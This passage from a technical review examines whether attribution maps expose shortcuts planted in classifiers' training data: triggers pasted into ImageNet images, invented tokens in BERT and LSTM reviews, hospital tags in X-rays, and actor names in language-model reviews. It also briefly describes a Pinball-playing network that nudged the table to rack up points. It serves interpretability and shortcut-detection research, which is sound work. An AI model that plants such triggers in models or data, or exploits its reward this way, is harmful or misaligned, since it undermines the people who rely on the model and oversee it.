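Similar maps are not necessarily a failure here, though. The network's predictions matched only about 93% of its training labels. If that figure includes the flipped labels, the network may have learned as few as a third of those. Also, a network that has memorised one particular dog as "bird" may still recognise the dog from the same pixels.

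Another experiment randomized the layers of VGG-16 starting from the top, as in the 2018 tests. It confirmed that Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, Deep Taylor decomposition and some related methods hardly respond to the upper layers.

Finally, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. They saw photographs, the classifier's predictions and maps from gradient saliency, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings were:

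| Classifier | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, participants gave the same median rating to the normal classifier and the one that relied on backgrounds. With the other two methods, they rated the background-reliant classifier lower, but some still recommended it, even though most said the map did not highlight the part they expected. They rejected the classifiers with wrong labels or randomized layers more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong. A classifier that uses a shortcut predicts correctly as long as the shortcut holds, so testers have to rely on the map. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may depend less on predictions in a task they know less well than identifying dog breeds.

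### Forcing the model to use the signal

Zhou and colleagues object to how the birds-and-dogs test establishes the correct answer. They trained a network on the same kind of data and found that it could be accurate using the background alone, the animal alone, or both. The 97% result therefore shows that a network can use the background, but not that it ignores the animal, and a faithful map might highlight both. Cutting out the animal also leaves a hole in its shape, so a map that marks only the background could still reflect the outline of a dog.

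Their remedy is to make the original content useless. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the signal according to the new label. For two classes, a network that ignores the signal can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r, 1 - r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the original photograph contains no information about the label, so no network can have an expected accuracy above 50% without the signal. A network could score higher by chance on a small test set, but with 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95% this way is below one in $10^{40}$.

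The region where a correct map should put its scores also needs care. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could call an image negative because the top is empty, and a map that marks the empty top would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every pixel that the signal could have changed, in images of either class. Their measure is the share of the absolute scores inside this region $F$:

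$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on two easily confused bird species with randomly assigned labels. The signal was a watermark, blur around the edges of the photograph, dimming in the centre, a stripe with shifted colours or a stripe of random pixels. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all their attribution scores should have fallen inside the altered region.

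None of the five methods (gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP) came consistently close. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. A map with evenly spread scores would have had a share of 40%.

The share is a harsh measure for small signals, because faint scores elsewhere add up. If a region covers 2% of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as the rest, a viewer would see it at once, yet its share is only 17%. Comparisons within one region avoid this problem, and Zhou and colleagues made three of them:

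- As a network trains, it relies more and more on the signal, so the share should rise with accuracy. It did so clearly only for SHAP on watermarks. The other trends were mild or noisy.
- The share should not depend on how visible the signal is, as long as the network uses it. SHAP gave higher shares to watermarks in larger type, so it was least useful for the faint signals that people are most likely to overlook.
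- As $r$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the original photograph becomes informative again, so the share may fall. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley value of the signal's contribution to accuracy is at least $1.5 - r$ of the total, or 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP's share fell on watermarks as it should, and gradient saliency stayed near the permitted range on images that had the watermark. The other signals showed no such pattern, even with SHAP.

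The third comparison judges the methods by a quantity that most of them don't claim to measure. The first comparison is more damaging, because a map that stays the same while a network's accuracy rises from chance to near-perfect can't reflect what the network learned.

### Rules that involve several objects

A timestamp is a simple shortcut because the network needs to find only one thing. Kim and colleagues also tested rules that combine several objects. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects in random places: the letter A or B, a large box and a small box. One of their rules reads:

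- if the large box is present, the label is 1 when the small box is also present and 0 when it is not;
- if the large box is absent, the label is 0 for an A and 1 for a B.

They trained networks on two simple rules, which depend on one object, and five complex rules. They verified that each network's accuracy was nearly perfect for every combination of objects. They then measured the share of each map's scores that fell on the objects that determine the label, and counted the map as successful if this share was above one half.

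Most methods passed on average on the simple rules, including Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, but gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Adding an irrelevant object to the image moved part of the scores onto that object, although the rule stayed the same. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded for every combination of objects on both simple rules.

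On the complex rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached one half on average, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. No method succeeded for every combination of objects, except ε-LRP on the rule "both boxes must be present". The Integrated Gradients maps highlighted essentially every object in the image whatever the rule, so a user could not have used them to tell which rule the network followed.

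Changing the network to AlexNet or VGG-16, or training it to resist small adversarial changes to the image, gave similar results. Using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds gave worse results, and each method's worst-case share was far below one half even for simple rules.

These results depend on what counts as the correct map. For example, the rule above assigns the label 0 to an image with an A and the large box. Changing the A to a B would not change the label, so Kim and colleagues expect the scores to fall on the box. Suppose the network outputs 0.5 when both objects are missing and 0 when either or both are present. The exact Shapley value is then −0.25 for each object. SHAP would fail the test without any error in calculation, because it also counts the cases in which the box is missing and the letter matters.

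The network must also detect that the small box is absent, but the expected map assigns no attribution to that absence. The verification confirms only that the predicted class is correct, so a letter could still change the score that the map explains without changing the class.

The methods are still inadequate for a user who wants to know what the network relied on in a particular image. But some of the failures occur because the methods measure something else, and better approximations would not remove them.

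### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran the test on text. They invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data and added examples in which these tokens determine the label. In the simplest shortcut, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label, and neither token predicts the label when the other is absent. Real classifiers learn similar shortcuts, such as relying on "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" by itself is weak evidence for the label.

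The data were short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and the networks were LSTMs and BERT. In the verification, networks trained with the shortcut reached at least 99.7% accuracy on test examples whose labels followed the shortcut. Networks trained on the original data got 50% on the same examples, so nothing else in the text could have predicted the label.

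Bastings and colleagues measured precision. For a shortcut of one token, this is how often that token has the highest score. For a shortcut of two tokens, it is the average share of them in the top two. The table gives the range over the three datasets:

| Network and shortcut | Gradient saliency | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one token | 0.37–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
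| LSTM, two tokens | 0.50–0.56 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.66–0.85 |
| BERT, one token | 0.99 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| BERT, two tokens | 0.87–1.00 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.59–0.88 |

Gradient saliency was nearly perfect on BERT but usually found only one of the two tokens on LSTMs. On the toxic comments, a developer would have had to read an average of 26 tokens down the LSTM's list to find both parts of the second shortcut. Gradient times input never missed a single token on an LSTM but did badly on BERT. A developer who chose a method from tests on one network could therefore pick the wrong one for the other.

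Small implementation choices mattered as much as the method. A token's gradient is a vector, and the scores in the table use that vector's length. Averaging its entries instead lets positive and negative values cancel, which reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why another group had found only 12 to 13% of single-token shortcuts.

For Integrated Gradients on BERT, the table uses a baseline of mask tokens. With a baseline of zeros, the precision was the same as for gradient times input on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This may be because BERT normalizes each token's embedding before using it, so shrinking the embedding towards zero has almost no effect on the output and the path from the baseline carries little information.

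All results come from one training run per network, so small differences mean little. The invented tokens also make the task easier than ordinary words would, since ordinary words have other uses in the text. Still, gradient saliency succeeded on BERT, which is good evidence that a map can reveal a shortcut, even one that depends on word order.

Attention weights did much worse in a similar test. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with attention classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. By contrast, when models first selected a few words and then classified from those alone, almost all the selected words were articles.

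### Inserted patches and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers in two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They pasted each trigger, a small picture such as a smiley or a clownfish, at a random position into one in every 3,000 training images and gave those images a new label. On ResNet-50, the four triggers changed the prediction to the new label in 92 to 98% of cases, which shows that the network relied on them.

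The researchers then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with a trigger. They measured the correlation between each attribution map and a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and did the same for the output of an edge detector.

Only Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Gradient saliency, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two methods that remove or shuffle features were slightly better than the edge detector on average. The others, including Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and Guided Backpropagation, were not.

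A filled-square mask favors Occlusion, whose scores also form squares. A map with strong positive and negative scores side by side on the patch would correlate poorly with the mask, even though a heat map of its absolute scores would show the patch clearly. Casper and colleagues also warn that Occlusion has trouble with very small features, large features and sets of features.

### Which signals the maps reveal

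The table lists the tests on images. Each study used its own measure, so entries can be compared only within a row. "SHAP" covers KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, sampled Shapley values and a gradient-based version, depending on the study.

| Signal and measure | Gradient saliency | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background: SSIM with the strict mask | 0.62 | 0.70 | – | 0.59 | 0.58 |
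| Patch: comparison with an edge detector | slightly better | not better | – | slightly better | slightly better when sampled, KernelSHAP not better |
| One object: average share of scores | below half | above half | above half | – | above half |
| Several objects: average share of scores | below half | about half | large drop | – | large drop |
| Watermark: rise in share with accuracy | mild or noisy | – | mild or noisy | mild or noisy | clear |
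| Blur, dimming, colour or noise: rise in share with accuracy | mild or noisy | – | mild or noisy | mild or noisy | mild or noisy |

Methods do best when the signal is a visible thing in one place. Such a signal consists of particular pixels, and covering them removes it. Blur consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels, which no single pixel carries. A detector of blur in a row of pixels makes this concrete:

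$$f(x) = -\sum_i (x_i - x_{i+1})^2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 2\,(x_{i-1} - 2x_i + x_{i+1})$$

The output is highest, at 0, when all the pixels are equal. Every gradient is also 0 at that point, so gradient saliency returns a blank map when the blur is strongest. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also returns a blank map, because every image on the path from black to the input is perfectly smooth. LIME replaces a patch with its average colour, which leaves a smooth patch unchanged.

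Real blur is less extreme, so the scores would be small instead of zero. Using sharp photographs as the baseline helps because the scores then no longer sum to zero. But the method must still divide the effect of blur among individual pixels, even though that effect comes from the differences between pixels.

Zhou and colleagues found that maps often revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They suggest that the network defaults to the negative class unless it detects the watermark. LIME can hide a watermark and measure how the output changes, but it can't easily add one where there is none. For the negative class, the map may therefore highlight the bird even though the network based its prediction on the missing watermark.

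Signals that combine several features are difficult for a different reason. A map has one number per feature, so it cannot show that the letter matters only if the box is absent. At best, it can mark every feature involved. The size of the gradient may have worked so well for pairs of words on BERT because the test required only that a method mark the tokens involved. Methods with signed scores had to place both tokens among those that favour the prediction, so a token with a negative score would have counted as missed.

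### Vision transformers and language models

Most of these tests used convolutional networks, LSTMs or BERT, and newer evidence suggests that results on one architecture don't carry over to another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including several kinds of vision transformer. Grad-CAM-type methods were less robust on transformers in which every patch can attend to every other. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, gave stable maps that located objects poorly.

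*HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on ten architectures and found none of the earlier methods reliable on every family of vision transformers. It also proposes its own method, so its authors had a reason to find fault with the others. Neither comparison uses planted signals. In both, a popular measure of faithfulness, the correlation between scores and changes in output, barely distinguished between methods, which makes a test with a known answer more valuable.

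*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) planted signals in the training data of vision transformers. It altered the brightness of some chest X-rays and added a timestamp to some images of the digestive tract. It then calculated how relevant each hidden unit was to a prediction and grouped images with similar patterns of relevance, instead of looking at maps of pixels. One group clearly centred on the altered brightness, but none centred on the timestamp.

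This is the opposite of what one would expect from the table above. A method that groups images doesn't need to locate the signal, which may explain why the brightness was easier to find. But the two signals were in different datasets, and a network that relied less on the timestamp would also produce this result.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report that conventional methods failed to expose shortcuts based on visible patches. Their own method, which links a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, did expose them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) attributes the problem to judging one image at a time. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their scores over a whole dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models. This could reveal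 a weak signal that a viewer would miss in any single map.

For language models, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews so that a name predicted the verdict. It intervened on parts of the model to trace how the shortcut worked. Early layers added information to the name, and certain attention heads in later layers used this information to change the prediction, in some cases before the model had processed the whole review.

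The study used these heads to build an attribution method that scores each token by what the heads pass from it to the output. This method separated planted names from other tokens better than the existing methods in the comparison. It had an advantage because it was designed after the study had shown how this kind of shortcut works. It could miss a shortcut that takes another route through the model.

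## Finding a shortcut nobody has pointed out

Suppose an engineer receives a trained network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a tag that one hospital adds to its images, and nobody has told her. In most tests with planted signals, the testers knew which part of the attribution map to check, but she doesn't. She may not even have any images with the tag.

Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim (2022) start from this example in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and conclude that attribution maps are unlikely to help her. But other researchers have used these maps to find real shortcuts, including one that had gone unnoticed for years.

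### Networks that rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and telling ten dog breeds apart. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: the hospital tag "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, that class was children who had not reached puberty. For each condition they trained five networks from different random starting weights.

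To verify that a network relied on the signal, they took images without it that the network did not assign to the linked class $c$. They added the signal and counted how often the answer changed to $c$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{answer is } c \text{ with the signal} \;\big|\; \text{answer is not } c \text{ without it}\big)$$

If pasting the tag onto 100 X-rays of older children changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. A spurious model scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, while a normal model scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

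This check is good because it doesn't depend on any attribution method, but it only counts changes of class. The tag may still slightly raise a normal model's probability of "pre-puberty", and a faithful map would then give the tag a small score.

### Comparing the maps

The study compares maps in four ways, each with SSIM:

| Measure | The two maps | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model on an image with the signal; ideal map that marks only the signal | The map reveals the signal |
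| Cause for concern | Spurious model and normal model, both on an image without the signal | The map gives no warning |
| False alarm | Spurious model and normal model, both on an image with the signal | The map may incriminate a normal model |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal model on an image with the signal; ideal map | The map may incriminate a normal model |

As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The next table shows their results for the tag. Each cell lists the results for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, in that order.

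| Measure | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |
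| False alarm against the ideal map | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues take the top row as evidence that maps can reveal a tag that the user already suspects. The bottom row considerably weakens that evidence. On hand X-rays, the Integrated Gradients map resembles the ideal map more when the network relies on the tag (0.67) than when it doesn't (0.46), as it should. But on dog photographs, the gradient saliency map resembles the ideal map less for the spurious model (0.71) than for the normal one (0.76), so an engineer who took resemblance as proof of a shortcut would reject the normal model first.

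The study infers from the bottom row that all four methods attribute the prediction to the tag even when the model ignores it. That may be true, but SSIM can't establish it, because the ideal map is blank outside the tag and SSIM is close to 1 wherever the two maps being compared are nearly blank. If the tag covers 2% of the image, a completely blank map would score above 0.9 against the ideal map. Measuring the share of the attribution scores that falls on the tag, as Zhou and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

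Guided Backpropagation has the highest values in every row, as expected from a method that traces the same edges for almost any model. It still responds to the tag, since on knees and dogs the gap between its top and bottom rows is larger than any other method's.

### What a low similarity can show

When the signal is unknown, the relevant row is "cause for concern", which compares the spurious and normal models' maps on images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps don't warn the user. By their definition, a high value would support this conclusion, but gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients have values of only 0.32 to 0.42, so their maps for the two models clearly differ. Only Guided Backpropagation has a result that supports their conclusion.

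The conclusion could still be right for a different reason. The engineer has only one model, so she can't compare its maps with a normal model's. She would have to notice that something is wrong with a single map of a hand. The image has no tag for the map to highlight, and a map that emphasises the wrist more than the fingers doesn't look suspicious.

The difference between the maps may also have nothing to do with the tag. Two normal networks trained from different random starting weights produce different maps. When Arun and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to detect pneumonia, the SSIM between the networks' maps was 0.270 for SmoothGrad and 0.836 for XRAI. On pneumothorax, every method except XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM scored below 0.5.

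Later studies found similar variation. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023) compared networks trained on different parts of the data to diagnose glaucoma from retinal photographs. For two of the four architectures, the median correlation between the networks' maps was generally between 0 and 0.25. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025), chest X-ray models differed only in their random starting weights, yet their maps varied substantially in how much they overlapped the regions experts had marked.

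A cause-for-concern value of 0.37 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar normal models' maps are to each other on the same images. If the maps of two normal models also have an SSIM of 0.37, reliance on the tag has no measurable effect on the map, but if they have an SSIM of 0.80, the effect is large. Adebayo and colleagues had five networks per condition and could have made this comparison, but they don't report it. The chest X-ray figures can't replace it because the images and networks are different.

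Images without the signal are also the hardest case. A company usually tests a network on images from the same source as the training data, so some of them will carry the tag. If a share $q$ of the images in a class has it, the probability that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen images has it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If one image in five has a tag, ten maps have an 89% chance of including a tagged image, but the chance falls to 1% if only one image in a thousand has it. The engineer must also choose the right class for the map. Adebayo and colleagues advise using the class that the signal goes with, since a map for another class may not show the tag.

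### The blurred background

The appendix gives the same measures for blur, except the comparison between the normal model's map and the ideal one:

| Measure | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.21, 0.13, 0.29 | 0.20, 0.18, 0.30 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.31 | 0.13, 0.31, 0.35 |
| Cause for concern | 0.28, 0.23, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.35 | 0.64, 0.67, 0.71 |
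| False alarm | 0.48, 0.36, 0.55 | 0.49, 0.38, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.47 | 0.51, 0.58, 0.73 |

Known-signal detection is far lower for the blur than for the tag, so even a user who suspects the blur would get little help from the maps. Part of the drop comes from the measure, because the ideal map now covers the whole background instead of a small tag, and a mostly blank map no longer resembles it.

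The figures are also uncertain. The table above gives 0.21 for gradient saliency and 0.13 for Guided Backpropagation, but another table in the appendix gives 0.70 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, under a different name. The general finding doesn't depend only on these numbers, since Zhou and colleagues also found that maps performed poorly on blur.

### Two hundred people with and without a warning

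SSIM doesn't measure what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. As in the 2020 study with planted backgrounds, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals.

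Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only the predictions. The study also included two explanations that don't score pixels:

- TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The user supplies images that show the concept, and TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from other images. It then measures how the class score changes along that direction.
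- Influence functions estimate how much each training image affects the network's error on a given test image, and rank the training images accordingly.

The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
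| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who used TCAV and had received the warning rejected the spurious model. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was 3, neither a recommendation nor a rejection, whether or not participants had received the warning.

Without a warning, SmoothGrad maps made people more hesitant about the spurious model, but not enough to stop it from going into use. SmoothGrad users rated it one point lower than the normal model, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The study marks the no-warning ratings of the spurious model as statistically significant for all three explanations. In the 2020 study, SmoothGrad users had given the spurious model a median of 2, perhaps because a whole background is easier to notice than a smaller signal.

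TCAV's advantage depends on the user already suspecting the right shortcut. Someone has to think of the tag, collect images that show it and test it as a concept. In the study, the scores for other concepts, such as the hand bones that radiologists examine, did not reveal that a model relied on the tag. TCAV had trouble detecting blur even when the researchers tested it directly.

Influence functions have a similar limitation. If a test image has the tag, the highest-ranked training images tend to have it too, but the user must choose such a test image and recognise what the results have in common.

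### A classifier in place of the analyst

A map may contain a trace of a shortcut that people can't see. To find out, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human analyst with a classifier:

1. Train 100 spurious and 100 normal networks from different random starting weights.
2. Compute maps with 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from a map which kind of network it explains.
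3. Test the classifier on new images, with maps from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. This design includes the comparison that the cause-for-concern measure lacks. The classifier is given maps from many normal networks, so it can score well only by finding a difference beyond the ordinary variation between training runs.

The idea has a basis in information theory. For the best possible classifier, the average loss in bits is

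$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of maps. It is 0 if spurious and normal networks produce maps with exactly the same frequencies, and 1 if no map could come from both. The trained classifiers were often too inaccurate for this equation to hold, which is why Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. A score near 0.5 can therefore mean either that the maps contain no trace of the shortcut or that the classifier failed to find it.

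The experiments tested Integrated Gradients on two sets of computer-generated images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects in a room). The planted signal was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. The table shows the accuracy for images without the signal, which are the ones that matter to an engineer who has never seen it. The "linked class" is the class that had the signal in training.

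| Signal | dSprites, linked class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, linked class | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always recognised a spurious network, even from the map of an image that had no signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person. They conclude that maps often contain substantial information about shortcuts in a form that people can't perceive.

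Influence-based explanations did better than the maps on dSprites, with an overall accuracy of 0.80 to 0.89, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for the maps. They did worse on 3dshapes, with 0.68 to 0.87, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for the maps.

None of this gives the engineer a usable tool. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had labelled as spurious or normal. The researchers had trained the spurious ones on a signal they chose, so the engineer would need to know the shortcut already to make such networks for her own case.

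The trace may also come from something other than reliance on the signal. A planted stripe makes the task easier, which may change how the whole network trains and how confident it becomes. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in output, so their overall size could reveal which network was trained with the stripe. Including normal networks trained on an easier version of the task could help test this.

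Cardozo and colleagues also tested the SSIM measures on artificial maps. In one comparison, the spurious model's map marked only the stripe and the normal model's map marked only the shape, yet the SSIM was 0.990. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection. SSIM gives such results when the scores in the maps are small relative to the constants in its formula. Their classifier reached 0.51 on the noise, as it should, since the noise contains no information.

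The real maps show the same mismatch. On 3dshapes, the cause-for-concern values were 0.81 to 0.85, which would count as high similarity, yet the classifier could tell the maps apart almost perfectly. So a high or low value isn't enough to determine whether the maps contain a trace of the shortcut.

### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes how attribution maps exposed a shortcut that nobody had planted. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on photographs from PASCAL VOC. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises small patterns in the image and applies a linear rule to the summary.

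The network and the older model recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 82% and 80%. But the network's LRP maps marked the horse and rider, while the older model's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for several years without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse.

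The engineer in the 2022 example lacks much of what made this discovery possible. The researchers had a second model that solved the task differently, so the odd map stood out. They also had images with the tag, which always appeared in about the same place, and they could edit the images to test their suspicion.

The editing matters because the map of the deep network was weak evidence by itself. The map came from the version of LRP with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which Sixt and colleagues later found to be nearly insensitive to the class, so it might have outlined the horse even if the network relied on something else.

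A network that learned to play the video game Pinball is another example. Its maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers, which a human player needs to keep the ball in play. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the maps to decide which moments of the game to watch, and saw that the network was nudging the table to roll the ball over a switch again and again.

### Clustering many maps

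Looking at maps one by one takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups them:

1. Compute a map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Find groups with many links inside them and few to the rest.
5. Have a person inspect examples from each group.

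To find the groups, let $W_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if not, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The matrix

$$L = D - W$$

has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group. With four maps, where the first two have a link and the last two have a link, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Groups in real data usually have a few links between them. Their eigenvalues are then close to zero instead of exactly zero, and a jump to the next eigenvalue shows roughly how many groups there are.

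SpRAy found four groups in the older model's horse maps: horse and rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and hurdles and other horse-riding surroundings. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the tag, because it covers only a few pixels. The tag stood out in the maps because those pixels had high scores.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. The researchers had made the photographs square by repeating the border pixels to fill the space at the edges. For aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. When they changed how they filled the edges, the network's output changed strongly.

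This is good evidence that maps can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, but the tag and the blue strips suited the method because both appeared in many images and in nearly fixed places. The tag formed two groups because its position differed between upright and wide photographs, so a tag in random positions might be spread across many groups or form none. A person must also recognise what each group has in common. The 2025 study of medical images in the previous section had mixed results with a related method.

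### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Their training data often took positive and negative images from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network. They used 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources could predict the diagnosis.

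The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a network on the Spanish data, where both kinds of image came from the same region, its performance also dropped sharply on outside images. Simpler models did no better. The gap did not close when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

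The drop suggested that the networks used a shortcut but didn't identify it. To find it, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Their baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

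Recognising these as a problem took medical knowledge. An arrow is obviously not a symptom, but a highlighted diaphragm could look reasonable to an engineer. Radiologists don't routinely use the diaphragm to assess COVID-19, and DeGrave and colleagues think it reflects differences in how patients stood and which side the machine imaged them from.

They also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed the side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. This confirmed, without relying on attribution scores, that the shortcuts were in the data.

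Finally, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the negative image's odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's as much. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where they tend to appear in positive ones, raised its log odds by 6.57. These results come from individual images, but they show that the marker and the position of the shoulders can strongly affect the prediction.

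The side markers were less surprising than the tag on the horses, because DeGrave and colleagues knew what kind of fault to look for before they saw an attribution map. An earlier study had already found that networks could use text on X-rays to detect pneumonia, and the way researchers had assembled the COVID-19 data made shortcuts likely.

Testing on outside data would not have exposed every shortcut either, because some work at more than one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patients' position carried over between their two datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women tested positive at every hospital, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still perform well on outside data.

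### Searching the data before looking at maps

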